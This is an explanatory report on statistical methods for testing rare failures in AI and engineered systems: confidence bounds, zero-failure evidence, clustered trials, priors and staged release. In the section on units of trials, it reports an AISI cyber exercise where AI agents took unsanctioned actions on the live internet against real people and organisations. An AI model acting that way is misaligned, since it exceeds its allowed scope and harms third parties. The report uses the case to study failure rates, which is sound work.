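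Listing several of the largest scores also helps. A list that begins 500 m, 1 m, 1 m suggests an isolated kind of failure, whereas 500 m, 310 m, 240 m looks more like a heavy tail. Each score in the list also has its own bound on the fraction of outcomes that exceed it. If more than a fraction e of outcomes exceed the r-th largest score, then fewer than r of the N trials landed in the worst fraction e, and the binomial distribution gives the chance of that. At 95% confidence, at most 4.7% of outcomes exceed the second-largest of 100 scores, and at most 6.2% exceed the third-largest.

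Chen and Zhou use these lower-ranked values to design controllers. If a few scores lie far beyond the others, they suggest designing for a value somewhat below the maximum, which can improve performance considerably but slightly increases risk. This is reasonable if exceeding the design value only degrades performance, but if the extreme scores are crashes, the procedure leaves out the trials that testers most need to investigate.

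### Designs tuned on the same trials

This guarantee assumes that the system was fixed before the trials began, and it does not hold in this form if designers use the trials to choose the system. Suppose that each of 1,000 candidate controllers misses by more than 10 m in 1% of landings. If designers run all of them on the same 299 sets of conditions, on average about 50 will show no miss above 10 m by luck. A designer who picks the controller with the smallest maximum miss will choose one of these, so its clean record is not good evidence that it misses by more than 10 m in fewer than 1% of landings.

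For a finite list of M candidates, the designer can replace d with d/M in the original formula, because the chance of a misleading result for at least one candidate is at most M times the chance for a single one. For 1,000 candidates, 99% coverage at 95% confidence then takes 986 trials instead of 299. The number of trials grows only with the logarithm of M, so even a long list is practical. Luque Sendra (2014) derives explicit sample sizes for such finite families, and also for convex design problems, in which the designer adjusts continuous variables.

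Scenario theory deals with the continuous case. A scenario is one random draw of conditions, and the designer looks for the best design that meets the requirements in all N scenarios. The problem is convex if the objective has no separate local optima and any blend of two acceptable designs is also acceptable. With n adjustable variables, at most n of the scenarios then determine the solution, and removing any of the others would leave it unchanged. The other scenarios therefore act much like fresh tests. The chance that the finished design violates the requirements in more than a fraction e of new cases is at most

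Σ C(N, i) e^i (1 − e)^(N − i), summed from i = 0 to n − 1,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i scenarios out of N. With one variable the sum is just (1 − e)^N, the original guarantee. This makes sense, because the sample maximum is itself the solution of a one-variable design problem, that of finding the lowest ceiling that covers all N scores. For 95% coverage at 95% confidence, one variable takes 59 scenarios, two take 93 and ten take 311.

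The two-variable case also arises in ordinary tests, such as when a tester reports the largest position error and the largest speed error from the same landings. To claim that at least 95% of landings stay below both values, the tester needs 93 trials, not the 59 needed for one. Pál and Makai similarly warn that two outputs can each meet a safety requirement separately but fail it jointly.

This form of the theory is of little direct use for a neural network trained on the scenarios, because training is not a convex problem. Even if it were, 1,000 adjustable weights would require more than 20,000 scenarios for 95% coverage. Other versions of the theory don't require convexity. In *A Data-driven Approach to Risk-aware Robust Design*, Crespo, Stanford and Alexandrov (2025) apply scenario methods at NASA to aircraft wings whose requirements can be checked only by simulation. To guard against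 overfitting, they require a design to work at and near each scenario. They also let the designer discard some of the hardest scenarios, which improves the objective but makes the design less robust.

One of their wings, designed with only 50 scenarios, had no failures in a Monte Carlo analysis with 10,000 samples. If those samples were independent of the design process, the original algebra applies without correction, and at 95% confidence at most 0.03% of cases drawn from the same distribution would fail. Developers of neural networks can likewise freeze the network, then draw new trials and treat it as a fixed system, however many weights it has. The guarantee no longer applies if they use the results to adjust the network and then report the same trials again.

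## How to read an observed failure rate

The sample maximum gives no direct estimate of how often a system fails, so testers also report the observed failure rate, k/N. If the trials are independent and each fails with the same probability p, k follows the binomial distribution:

P(k failures) = C(N, k) p^k (1 − p)^(N − k),

where C(N, k) again counts the ways to choose k of the N trials. The average count is Np. This formula starts from a known p, whereas testers know k and want to know which values of p could plausibly have produced it. (They know only the failures they detected, so any failure they missed counts as a success.)

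### The exact interval

The standard solution is the Clopper-Pearson interval, published in 1934. At 95% confidence, its upper limit is the failure probability p at which k or fewer failures would have a 2.5% chance of occurring. Its lower limit is the value of p at which k or more failures would have a 2.5% chance. For three failures in 1,000 trials, the limits are 0.06% and 0.87%, so the upper limit is about 14 times the lower. Statisticians call the interval exact because it is calculated directly from the binomial formula. It contains the true p in at least 95% of repeated tests, whatever p is.

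Many reports use a normal approximation instead, k/N plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is the square root of (k/N)(1 − k/N)/N. The two methods agree well when there are many failures and badly when there are few:

| Failures in 1,000 trials | Normal approximation, 95% | Exact interval, 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.10% to 0.30% | 0.003% to 0.56% |
| 3 | −0.04% to 0.64% | 0.06% to 0.87% |
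| 10 | 0.38% to 1.62% | 0.48% to 1.83% |
| 100 | 8.1% to 11.9% | 8.2% to 12.0% |

The low upper limits are a more serious problem than the negative lower limits, which are impossible but harmless. When Np is small, the binomial distribution has a long tail towards high counts, which a symmetric interval does not reflect. As with controller A's mean, a test that happens to contain few failures produces both a low estimate and a narrow interval. If p is 0.3%, about 20% of tests with 1,000 trials contain no failure or only one, and in all of these the normal interval lies entirely below the true p. The exact interval contains p in about 99% of all 1,000-trial tests at this p, which is above its nominal level.

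Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, checked these methods on 80,000 simulated language-model evaluations with between 3 and 100 questions each. With 100 questions, 95% normal intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. This small shortfall may understate the problem for rare failures, because the simulated accuracies were spread evenly between 0 and 1 and few were as extreme as a rare failure rate. Bowyer and colleagues consider the exact interval too wide and prefer either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which uses a standard error calculated from each candidate value of p instead of from k/N. For three failures in 1,000 trials, the Wilson interval runs from 0.10% to 0.88%. Its upper limit, which matters most for safety, is almost the same as the exact interval's, so either method works here.

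### How many trials a rate needs

The standard error of k/N, as a fraction of p, is

√((1 − p)/(Np)).

Rarer failures need far more trials to estimate with the same relative precision. Estimating a failure rate of p = 0.0001 with a standard error of 10% of p takes about a million trials, which would contain about 100 failures. For p = 0.01, it takes about 9,900 trials.

Testers can easily miss this if they state precision in percentage points. Engineers who study hardware faults often state it that way, as Ruospo, Sonza Reorda and colleagues do in *An Effective Iterative Statistical Fault Injection Methodology for Deep Neural Networks*. They estimated how often a permanent memory fault would make an image classifier choose a wrong label. In each trial they forced one bit of one weight to a fixed value and ran the network on 10,000 test images. For a small network, ResNet20, they also spent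 37 days testing all 17.2 million possible faults and found that 1.16% were critical, so they could compare their sample estimates with the true rate.

The usual number of trials for a margin of error h is approximately

N = z² p(1 − p)/h²,

where z is 2.58 for 99% confidence. (A correction reduces N when the sample is a large share of all possible faults.) Since p is unknown, the cautious choice is p = 0.5, which gives the largest N. For a margin of one percentage point on ResNet20, this means 16,625 faults.

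Ruospo and colleagues size a small first batch by assuming p = 0.5, then use the observed failure rate to decide how many more faults to inject. In one run, the first 670 faults gave a rate of 1.32% with a margin of 1.14 percentage points. A second batch brought the total to 876 faults and the margin to 0.98 points, so the test stopped. Ten runs averaged 980 faults. For a margin of 0.1 points, they needed about 70,000 faults on average, compared with 1.5 million under the cautious rule of assuming p = 0.5 throughout. Most of the reduction comes from replacing p = 0.5 with the observed rate. An earlier batch method needed about 15% more faults than theirs at the 0.1-point margin and 2% more at 0.01 points.

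These savings are real, but the target margin has to be small compared with the failure rate. Ruospo and colleagues themselves note that a margin of five percentage points around an estimate of 0.16% leaves a range from 0 to 5.16%. The formula can also make a few trials seem enough to measure a rare failure. With p = 0.0001 and a margin of 0.1 percentage points, it gives a sample size of only 666 trials, and 94% of such tests would contain no failures.

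The stopping rule uses the normal approximation, so if the first batch contains no failures, the calculated margin of error is zero and the test stops, however strict the target was. More generally, the test tends to stop early when a batch happens to contain few failures, whereas a batch with many leads to more trials, which can correct the estimate. This makes the reported rate slightly too low on average. The effect should be small when the test ends with hundreds of failures, but it could matter when there are only a handful. It would be safer to decide when to stop using an exact upper confidence limit on the failure rate, if testers also allow for checking it several times.

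### Comparing two systems

Suppose system X has no failures in 1,000 trials and system Y has three in 1,000. This is weak evidence that Y is less reliable. If both systems had the same failure probability, each of the three failures would be about equally likely to occur in either test. The probability that all three would occur in Y's test is about 0.125, and the same is true for X's test. Fisher's exact test, the standard method for comparing two small counts, adds these probabilities to give a two-sided p-value of about 0.25. Two equally reliable systems with three failures between them would therefore show a difference this large about a quarter of the time.

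If systems X and Y are each tested 1,000 times and X never fails, Y must fail at least six times for the p-value to be below 0.05. If Y's true failure probability is 0.3% and X's is zero, testers need roughly 2,700 trials of each system for an 80% chance of a p-value below 0.05.

Bowyer and colleagues object that Fisher's test is too conservative for small samples. They recommend a Bayesian comparison that starts by treating every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. On the same counts, that method gives a probability of about 94% that Y is worse than X. This is more informative than a p-value of 0.25, and a buyer who had to choose now should choose X. But the 95% interval for the difference includes zero, so the Bayesian method doesn't clearly separate the systems either.

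Testing two systems under the same random conditions can make a difference in their reliability easier to detect. Suppose X fails in 10 of 1,000 trials and Y fails in 20 of 1,000. If the two tests used separate conditions, Fisher's p-value is about 0.1. If they shared conditions and Y failed in all 10 trials where X failed, the comparison depends on Y's other 10 failures. If the systems were equally reliable, the chance that all 10 came from the same system would be about 0.002. Sharing conditions would not have helped if X had failed zero times and Y three times, because the systems would have had no failures in common.

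### What a threshold discards

A failure count doesn't measure how severe each failure was. If landing more than 10 m from the target counted as a failure, controller A's failure probability would be 0.001 whether its failed landings missed by 20 m or 500 km. Testers can list the score of each failed trial beside the rate when there are few failures, or report the rate at several thresholds when there are many.

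The observed failure rate can also depend on the threshold used to define failure. In *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026) trained language models to detect made-up answers, repeating each training set-up 59 times with different seeds. They counted a run as failed if its balanced accuracy, which is 0.50 for guessing, fell below a chosen threshold. For the RoBERTa-base model, no runs failed at a threshold of 0.50, 24 failed at 0.55 and 46 failed at 0.70. With the threshold at 0.50, 24 runs passed even though they were little better than guessing.

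Moving the failure threshold after seeing the results biases the observed failure rate. Suppose testers planned to count any landing more than 8.5 m from the target as a failure, and three of 1,000 landings fail, missing by 8.7, 9.1 and 9.8 m. Raising the limit to 10 m lowers the observed rate from 0.3% to zero. Testers could get a rate of zero from any test by setting the limit just above the largest error. But on average, about one in 1,000 further landings would exceed that error, so a reported rate of zero is too low.

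The guarantee for the sample maximum still holds, so we can be 95% confident that at most 0.3% of landings miss by more than 10 m. But the original question was about misses above 8.5 m, for which the 95% upper bound is 0.77%. Choosing a threshold after seeing the results is a bigger problem when comparing systems. Someone who tries ten thresholds and reports only the one with the largest difference will too often find an apparently significant difference, even between identical systems.

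### Recipe cards for repeated training

Choi and colleagues propose making developers commit to such choices in advance. Many organisations rerun a published training set-up, which Choi and colleagues call a recipe, on their own data or at each update. But when Choi and colleagues surveyed the published descriptions of 300 fine-tuned language models, they found none that reported how often training failed and only three that reported results from more than one run.

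Their remedy is a "recipe card". Before the first run, the developer fixes the bar, the tolerance (the largest acceptable failure rate), the error level d and the number of runs. Every run counts, including any the developer would normally discard. The card then reports an exact upper confidence bound on the failure probability and labels the claim "established" if the bound is within the tolerance. If no run fails, establishing the claim takes 22 runs when the tolerance and the error level are both 10%, 59 when both are 5% and 459 when both are 1%. These numbers come from the same formula as the guarantee for the sample maximum.

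With 59 runs and an error level of 10%, observing no failures gives an upper bound of 3.8% on the failure rate, which is within a 10% tolerance. Observing three failures gives an upper bound of 11.0%, which does not establish that the failure rate is within tolerance, although the observed rate is only 5%. A recipe with a true failure rate of 5% passes with probability 0.43, and the developer would need 128 runs to raise that to 0.80. For the smallest model, 59 runs took about seven minutes, but that many runs would be impractical for a model that takes weeks to train.

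Choi and colleagues applied the rule to 36 recipes, with 59 runs of each (2,124 in total) and a bar of 0.70. A rule that approves any recipe with a mean score above the bar accepted 27, but 15 of those had failed in more than 10% of their runs. The recipe card established nine recipes. Approving recipes with an observed failure rate of at most 10% was reasonable after all 59 runs, when 12 qualified. After only five runs, 19 qualified, because five clean runs counted as a zero failure rate.

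A developer who adds runs after a disappointing result has to report the first result on the card and split the error level between the two verdicts. A card also applies only to the data used in its runs. The recipe for a model called BERT-base had no failures in 59 runs on the original question-answering data, but a version adapted to dialogue data failed in 20 of 29 runs.

### Trials that come in groups

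All these calculations assume independent trials. Testers of language models often break this assumption by sampling several answers to each prompt. A prompt that produces one harmful answer is more likely than other prompts to produce another.

Suppose each prompt gets m trials, and the outcomes of any two trials on the same prompt have correlation r. The variance of the number of failures is then 1 + (m − 1)r times what it would be for independent trials, because each outcome is correlated with m − 1 others. The effective number of trials is therefore about

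N/(1 + (m − 1)r).

With 100 prompts, 10 answers to each and r = 0.5, the 1,000 answers count as about 182 independent trials. Sampling 100 answers to each prompt would give 10,000 answers, but these would count as only about 198 independent trials, so the tester needs new prompts to learn more about the average failure rate.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect on school mathematics problems built from templates, where problems from one template differ only in details such as names and numbers. Across repeated draws of 100 problems, the standard deviation of the model's score was 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from 10. Intervals that assumed independence stayed about the same width, so the share that contained the true score fell from 99% to 51%. The correlation r was 0.74, which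 makes 100 problems from 10 templates worth about 13 independent ones. For a set of programming tasks grouped by software project, r was only about 0.04, so testers cannot assume one value suits every test.

The correction depends on r, which is hard to estimate from a test with few groups. Qiu estimated r from separate data and widened the intervals by the square root of 1 + (m − 1)r. On the mathematics problems, this raised coverage to between 93% and 98% for the average success rate of a single attempt, but it was as low as 76% for the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. Bowyer and colleagues also found that the usual correction for grouped questions left intervals too narrow in small evaluations. Only a Bayesian model that included differences between groups came close to the intended coverage.

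Both studies dealt mainly with ordinary successes and errors. Rare failures are harder to analyze because r is difficult to estimate from a handful of them, and it could be close to 1 if a few prompts fail almost every time. It is simpler to count each prompt once, as failed if any of its m answers failed. The exact interval is then valid if the prompts are independent, but it applies to the share of prompts with at least one failure, which grows with m.

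### Actions, runs and models

Testers need to decide what counts as one trial before they calculate a failure rate. The *Incident Report* published in August 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, shows why. It describes a cybersecurity exercise that AISI ran 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, an AI agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet that targeted real people and organisations. Investigators catalogued 19 such actions.

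If the unit is the run, the observed failure rate is 10 out of 122, or 8.2%, with an exact 95% interval of about 4% to 15%. Dividing the 19 actions by the 122 runs gives 15.6%, which isn't a failure rate because one run can contain several actions. The total number of actions could even exceed 122, so the binomial formula doesn't apply to it.

That rate combines results from seven models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the unsanctioned actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run, so nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs contained at least one. That is a rate of 21%, with an exact interval of 10% to 36%. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was one run in 35, or 3%, with an interval of 0.1% to 15%. The other five models took no unsanctioned actions in a combined 44 runs. The overall 8.2% therefore depends on how often the testers ran each model. If they had run every model equally often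 and each model's rate had stayed the same, the overall rate would have been about 3.4%.

Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because the runs were not independent. AISI states that the 19 cases "were not separate incidents" and came mainly from one sustained line of activity. Agents in some runs also found and reused accounts and materials that an earlier agent had left online, so one failure could make another more likely. The published counts are not enough to estimate the correlation between runs.

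The rate also comes from unusual test conditions. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In some runs, the agent concluded from a faulty prompt that it could not solve the task within the intended limits. AISI says it cannot yet estimate how likely such behaviour is under other conditions.

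## What zero observed failures can and cannot show

When a test contains no failures, the strength of the evidence depends entirely on the number of trials, N. The 95% upper confidence bound on the failure probability p is 26% after 10 clean trials and 1.5% after 200.

### The rule of three

The bound comes from the same calculation as the guarantee for the sample maximum, with failures in place of the worst fraction e of outcomes. The upper bound U is the value of p at which the chance of a clean test, (1 − p)^N, has fallen to d:

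(1 − U)^N = d, so U = 1 − d^(1/N).

For 95% confidence, ln d is very close to −3. When U is small, ln(1 − U) is close to −U, so U is approximately 3/N. Statisticians call this the rule of three. At 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, and at 99.9% it becomes 6.9.

| Trials | 95% bound with no failures | Rule of three | 95% bound with one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 52.7% | 75% | 75.1% |
| 59 | 4.95% | 5.08% | 7.8% |
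| 100 | 2.95% | 3.00% | 4.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.300% | 0.47% |
| 2,995 | 0.100% | 0.100% | 0.16% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 0.030% | 0.047% |
| about 3 million | 0.0001% | 0.0001% | 0.00016% |

Showing with 95% confidence that the failure probability p is below 0.001 takes 2,995 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about 3 million. A single failure in N trials raises the upper bound on p from 3.0/N to about 4.7/N. Testers who want to allow for one failure and still show that p is below 0.001 have to plan about 4,740 trials from the start.

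These bounds are one-sided. The Clopper-Pearson interval described earlier reserves 2.5% for each end, so with no failures its upper limit is about 3.7/N.

### Two tests without failures

The first row of the table comes from experiments in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026). Pan trained image classifiers to resist adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to make the classifier mislabel it. A version of this training that uses less compute sometimes collapses. In one run, accuracy under a strong attack fell from 45% to 0.5% within one pass through the training data, while the classifier still resisted the weak attack used in training. Pan added a guard that resets the weights to their running average whenever accuracy under the strong attack drops by more than eight percentage points. On one set of images, half of the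 runs collapsed without the guard, and none of four runs collapsed with it.

Pan notes that zero collapses in four runs is consistent with a collapse rate as high as 53%. Even if the guard had no effect and half of all runs still collapsed, four clean runs would occur about 6% of the time. A controlled comparison of two runs that were identical up to the 18th pass provides better evidence. In one, a guard set to react to a drop of eight points rescued the run, which finished with 50.6% accuracy under attack. In the other, a guard set to ten points reacted one pass later, and the run finished at 7.9%. This shows that the guard can prevent a collapse, but not how often it will.

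Mao (2026), in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure*, made a software tool fail at random while three small language models used it repeatedly, to test whether models explain a failure at greater length when failures are rarer. Mao ran 30 combinations of model and settings at each of the three lowest failure rates (0.1%, 0.05% and 0.01%), with 50 trials per combination. None of the 90 combinations contained a failure. This is unsurprising, because 50 trials have a 95% chance of containing no failures at a rate of 0.1%, and a higher chance at the lower rates. An early version of the analysis seemed to show explanations shrinking sharply at the rarest rates, much as the original hypothesis had predicted, but the models had no failures to explain. Mao calls this an "empty-tail artifact" and recommends checking the number of failures at each rate before interpreting a curve.

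The 1,500 trials in this study are also far from independent, because at each rate all 30 combinations used the same random seed to schedule the failures. Treating the trials as independent would give an upper bound of 0.2%. If the 30 schedules were identical, the correct bound is the one for 50 trials, 5.8%.

### What 95% confidence means

After 1,000 clean trials, testers may state with 95% confidence that p is below 0.3%. This does not imply a 95% probability that p is below 0.3%, although people often read it that way.

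Suppose a developer has 1,000 candidate controllers, of which 990 fail in 0.4% of trials and 10 fail in 0.01%, and tests each one 1,000 times. On average, about 18 of the worse controllers and nine of the better ones will have no failures. About two thirds of the controllers with clean records therefore have a failure probability above 0.3%, the 95% upper confidence bound for zero failures in 1,000 trials. The bound is still valid, since it falls below the true failure probability for only about 18 of the 1,000 controllers. But the 95% applies to all the tests, including those with failures. The probability that a controller with a clean record is a good one also depends on how common good controllers were to begin with.

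### Bayesian estimates and their priors

Bayesian methods include this background information explicitly. They start with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the assessor believes about p before the test, and multiply it by the probability of the results at each value of p. If the prior is uniform, so that every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the distribution after N clean trials has density

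(N + 1)(1 − p)^N.

The probability that the next trial fails is the average of p under this distribution, which is 1/(N + 2) by Laplace's rule of succession. After 1,000 trials without a failure, that probability is 1 in 1,002. With this prior, there is a 95% probability that p is below about 3/N.

However, a uniform prior is a strange belief about a controller that engineers have designed to work. It implies a 50% chance that the controller fails in more than half of its trials, and only a 0.1% chance that p is below 0.001. Other priors give quite different answers from the same 1,000 clean trials:

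| Prior | Probability that p is below 0.001, before the test | After 1,000 clean trials | Chance that the next trial fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.1% | 63% | 1 in 1,002 |
| Jeffreys prior, a common default with more weight near 0 and 1 | 2% | 84% | 1 in 2,002 |
| Equal weight to each factor of ten from one in a billion to 1 | 67% | 98% | about 1 in 13,000 |

The three priors would give almost the same answer if there were hundreds of failures, but with none, the choice of prior changes the estimated chance of failure by a factor of 13. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of autonomous vehicles, warns that when there are no failures, adding assumptions just to complete the prior can lead to dangerously unsound conclusions.

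The study uses conservative Bayesian inference, a method that Strigini, Zhao and colleagues have developed for safety assessment. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, such as "I am 90% sure that p is at most 0.0001". Infinitely many priors fit this statement, and the method uses whichever one gives the least favourable conclusion.

If the assessor wants to claim that p is at most 0.001, the least favourable prior puts the 90% at exactly 0.0001 and the other 10% just above 0.001, where a clean test is most likely to miss the problem. After N clean trials, the probability that the claim is true is then at least

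0.9 × 0.9999^N / (0.9 × 0.9999^N + 0.1 × 0.999^N).

For 1,000 trials this is 95.7%. If the assessor had been only 50% sure at the start, the result would be 71%, and it would take about 3,270 clean trials to reach 95%. Assessors still have to justify their starting confidence, but they no longer have to specify the rest of the prior distribution. The method needs some starting confidence because, without any, the least favourable prior puts all the probability just above 0.001, and no number of clean trials changes the conclusion.

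### Why testing alone cannot establish very small probabilities

N trials without a failure are very weak evidence about failures much rarer than 1/N. A perfect system always passes N trials, and a system with failure probability p passes them all with probability (1 − p)^N. Passing therefore favours the perfect system by a factor of 1/(1 − p)^N, which is about 1.001 for 1,000 trials and p equal to one in a million. An assessor who was unsure which system they were testing would be almost exactly as unsure after the test.

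Two 1993 papers worked out what this means for life-critical software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a failure probability of one in a billion for a 10-hour mission, the level that concerned NASA. Its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours, so testers running one copy would wait about 1.14 million years on average for a single failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would wait 114 years. To establish the requirement at 95% confidence, they would have to test for three times as long without a failure.

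Faster testing helps only with some systems. Butler and Finelli calculated the expected waiting time if each test input takes a tenth of a second. The wait is still 1.14 million years for a system that receives ten inputs a second in real use, but it falls to 1.32 years for one that receives a single input a day, because a 10-hour mission then contains less than one input. They consider faster testing of little help for real-time systems such as flight controls, which need about ten inputs a second or more, and they add that slower systems usually take longer to process each input.

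Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian methods. If a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, they give the probability that it runs for at least another t hours as

((b + t₀)/(b + t₀ + t))^a,

where a and b describe the assessor's prior belief. For an assessor with no prior knowledge, they set a to 1 and b to 0. There is then an even chance that the next failure comes within another t₀ hours. To expect a median of a billion hours before the next failure, this assessor would have to watch a billion hours of faultless operation.

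The formula also shows that a short test adds little to a strong belief. When a is 1, the median time to the next failure is b + t₀, so the test raises the median only by its own length. To reach a median of a million hours after a 1,000-hour test, an assessor must have started with a median of 999,000 hours.

Littlewood and Strigini consider it reasonable to require that an aircraft system fail catastrophically no more than once per billion flight hours, even though nobody can demonstrate this by testing. They point out that at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have roughly a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and the system would be only one of many on each aircraft.

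### What prior evidence has to show

The standard reply is that nobody relies on tests alone. Engineers trust a new bridge because they understand the materials and design it to carry more weight than it ever will. Littlewood and Strigini accept this in principle, and most of their paper examines whether other evidence can justify a strong enough prior belief in the software's reliability.

One possible source of evidence is the developer's track record. If a development method has produced n systems and all of them met the requirement, a uniform prior gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next one will too. Eight successes in a row give 90%, which is useful but far from certain. The estimate also assumes that the new system is similar to the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini found no accepted way to measure how similar two pieces of software are. This assumption can fail badly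 with neural networks. The recipe that Choi and colleagues found reliable on question-answering data failed in most runs on dialogue data.

Redundancy could also make failures rarer. If two systems each failed once in 10,000 uses and their failures were independent, both would fail on the same use only once in 100 million uses. But experiments with separately written versions of the same program found much less improvement than independence would imply, partly because some inputs are difficult for every version.

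Mathematical proof can rule out whole classes of failure, but only for a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may not match reality. Stress testing works for bridges because a structure that holds a large load will also hold a smaller one. Software failures usually come from particular combinations of events, so passing a hard test does not guarantee passing an easier one.

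An assessor can legitimately combine these kinds of evidence by using the conclusion from the track record as the prior for the test, and will be more confident than with either alone. Littlewood and Strigini expected the gain to be modest, because most track records, read reasonably, do not support a strong prior belief.

Eighteen years later, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) objected to readers who had taken their earlier paper to set a fixed limit, often a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. They had meant that the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. Much faster computers had by then made very long simulated tests practical. They argued that this makes doubts about the test itself matter more, such as whether the program that checks each output is correct. If there is a 1% chance that this program would miss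 every failure, even a billion trials without an observed failure cannot rule that out.

They also argued that good development practice is mainly evidence that a system has no faults at all, since its purpose is to avoid and remove them. Suppose an assessor has good reason to be 90% sure that a system can never fail. Even under the least favourable assumption about the remaining 10%, after 1,000 trials without a failure there is about a 90% chance that the next million uses will also be free of failures. With a uniform prior on the failure probability, the chance would be 0.1%. Almost all of the confidence comes from the original belief, so the evidence for that belief needs more scrutiny than the 1,000 trials. For a large neural network in an open environment, it is hard to see what could justify 90% confidence that it will never fail.

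### From a bound to failures in use

Even a small bound on failure probability can allow many failures when a system is widely used. If a system has failed in none of 1,000 trials, its failure probability could be as high as 0.3%, which would mean about 3,000 failures in a million uses. The probability could also be zero, so 3,000 is not a forecast. A simulated humanoid whose controller fails about once in 110,000 episodes would complete 99% of 1,000-trial tests without a failure, but would fail about nine times in a million episodes.

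If each use fails independently with probability p, the expected number of failures in M uses is Mp, but the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^M. When p is one in a million and M is one million, the expected number is 1, but the chance of at least one failure is 63%. There is a 37% chance of no failures, and the average is still 1 because there is a 26% chance of two or more.

Operators who cannot tolerate any failure need a much smaller p. To keep the chance of at least one failure in M uses below 5%, p must be below about 0.051/M. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 58 trials without a failure for each planned use, which means 59 trials for a single use and about 58 million for a million uses.

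When such a test is impossible, operators can expand use in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes one such scheme, "confidence bootstrapping", which uses conservative Bayesian inference to predict the probability that the next period of operation will be free of failures. Early stages are small, and each stage without failures supports a larger one.

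The rule of succession gives a rough estimate of how quickly a staged release can expand. After N trials without a failure, the probability that the next M uses are also free of failures is (N + 1)/(N + M + 1). After 1,000 such trials, an operator who accepts a 5% risk of failure in each stage can allow about 50 uses, then slightly more in the next stage. Another 1,000 uses take about 14 stages, and the chance of at least one failure during them is about 50%, the same as in a single release of 1,000. Staging helps because the operator can stop after the first failure, before most of the planned uses have taken place.

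### When the bound does not hold

The bound 3/N applies only to the test distribution. Suppose fog occurs in 0.1% of test conditions but 10% of real use, and a controller always fails in fog and only in fog. A test of 1,000 trials has a 37% chance of containing no fog, in which case the tester would report a failure probability below 0.3%, when the probability in real use is 10%. If no condition is more than c times as common in real use as in the test, multiplying the bound by c gives a valid bound for real use. In this example c is at least 100, so the corrected bound is at least 30%, which is too loose to be of much use. Including more fog in the test would be better.

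The bound also assumes that testers recognise every failure. If their detector catches only a share s of failures, the probability of a detected failure is sp, and a test with no detected failures shows only that p is below about 3/(sN). The bound doubles if the detector catches half of all failures and grows tenfold if it catches a tenth. Pan reports a failure that such a detector would miss, a collapsed training run in which accuracy under attack stayed high on the validation images that the guard monitors but fell sharply on the separate test images.

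Testers can estimate s by planting known failures. If the detector catches 45 of 50, the exact lower limit on s is 78% at 97.5% confidence. If 1,000 trials produce no detected failures, dividing the 97.5% upper bound on the detected failure rate by this limit gives an upper bound on p of 0.47%, with 95% confidence overall. But planted failures may be easier to detect than real ones, in which case the upper bound on p should be higher.

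Repeating a test until it passes invalidates the bound. A system that fails in 1% of trials has a 5% chance of passing 299 trials in a row. If testers start again after each failure, they get a clean run of 299 after about 1,900 trials on average, having seen about 19 failures. The full record shows a failure rate of about 1%, but someone who sees only the last 299 trials would conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. To allow one retest, testers can split the error level between the two attempts, as Choi and colleagues require for recipe cards, and each attempt then needs 368 clean trials.

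Stopping early does not invalidate the bound if no failures have occurred. A tester who planned 1,000 trials but stopped after 300 without a failure can use the bound for 300. That bound is too low only if the system passes every trial up to the point where the bound first drops below the system's true p. The chance of that is at most d, whatever made the tester stop.

### Patching after each failure

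Developers usually respond to a failure by fixing it. If a language model gives a harmful answer in trial 700 and its developers retrain it, the next 300 clean trials are evidence about a new model, and they support a bound of 1% on its failure rate, not 0.3%. Counting the earlier trials would require evidence that the retraining did no harm elsewhere. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much a bad fix can increase the failure rate, and that the only apparent way to gain confidence in a fix is to run the program for a long time without a failure.

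Engineers have tried to get around this with reliability growth models, which use the times between successive failures to predict how reliable a program is after the latest fix. These models can work well when the required reliability is modest, but reliability improves more slowly as testing continues because testing tends to find the most frequent faults first. In one command and control system, the estimated mean time to the next failure rose from 289 units of running time after 40 failures to 1,054 after 130. This was less than a fourfold increase, while total testing time rose almost twelvefold.

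Butler and Finelli extrapolated this process to a failure rate of one in a billion 10-hour missions, using data from an experiment with six programs. In the first program, removing six bugs had cut the chance of failure per input from 98% to 0.08%. On the fitted trend, developers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing. For the other five programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. These figures assume that the trend continues far beyond the data and that every fix works.

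### The sampling limit of randomized smoothing

In randomized smoothing, the zero-failure bound leads to a worst-case guarantee. The version that Cohen and colleagues published in 2019 protects an image classifier against small changes to its input. It adds random normal noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, runs the network on each copy, and returns the most common label.

Let q be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and let z be the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability q. If an attacker changes the image by a total distance r, the probability of that label is still at least the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z − r/σ. This is above one half as long as r is less than σz, so no change smaller than σz, the certified radius, can alter the returned label.

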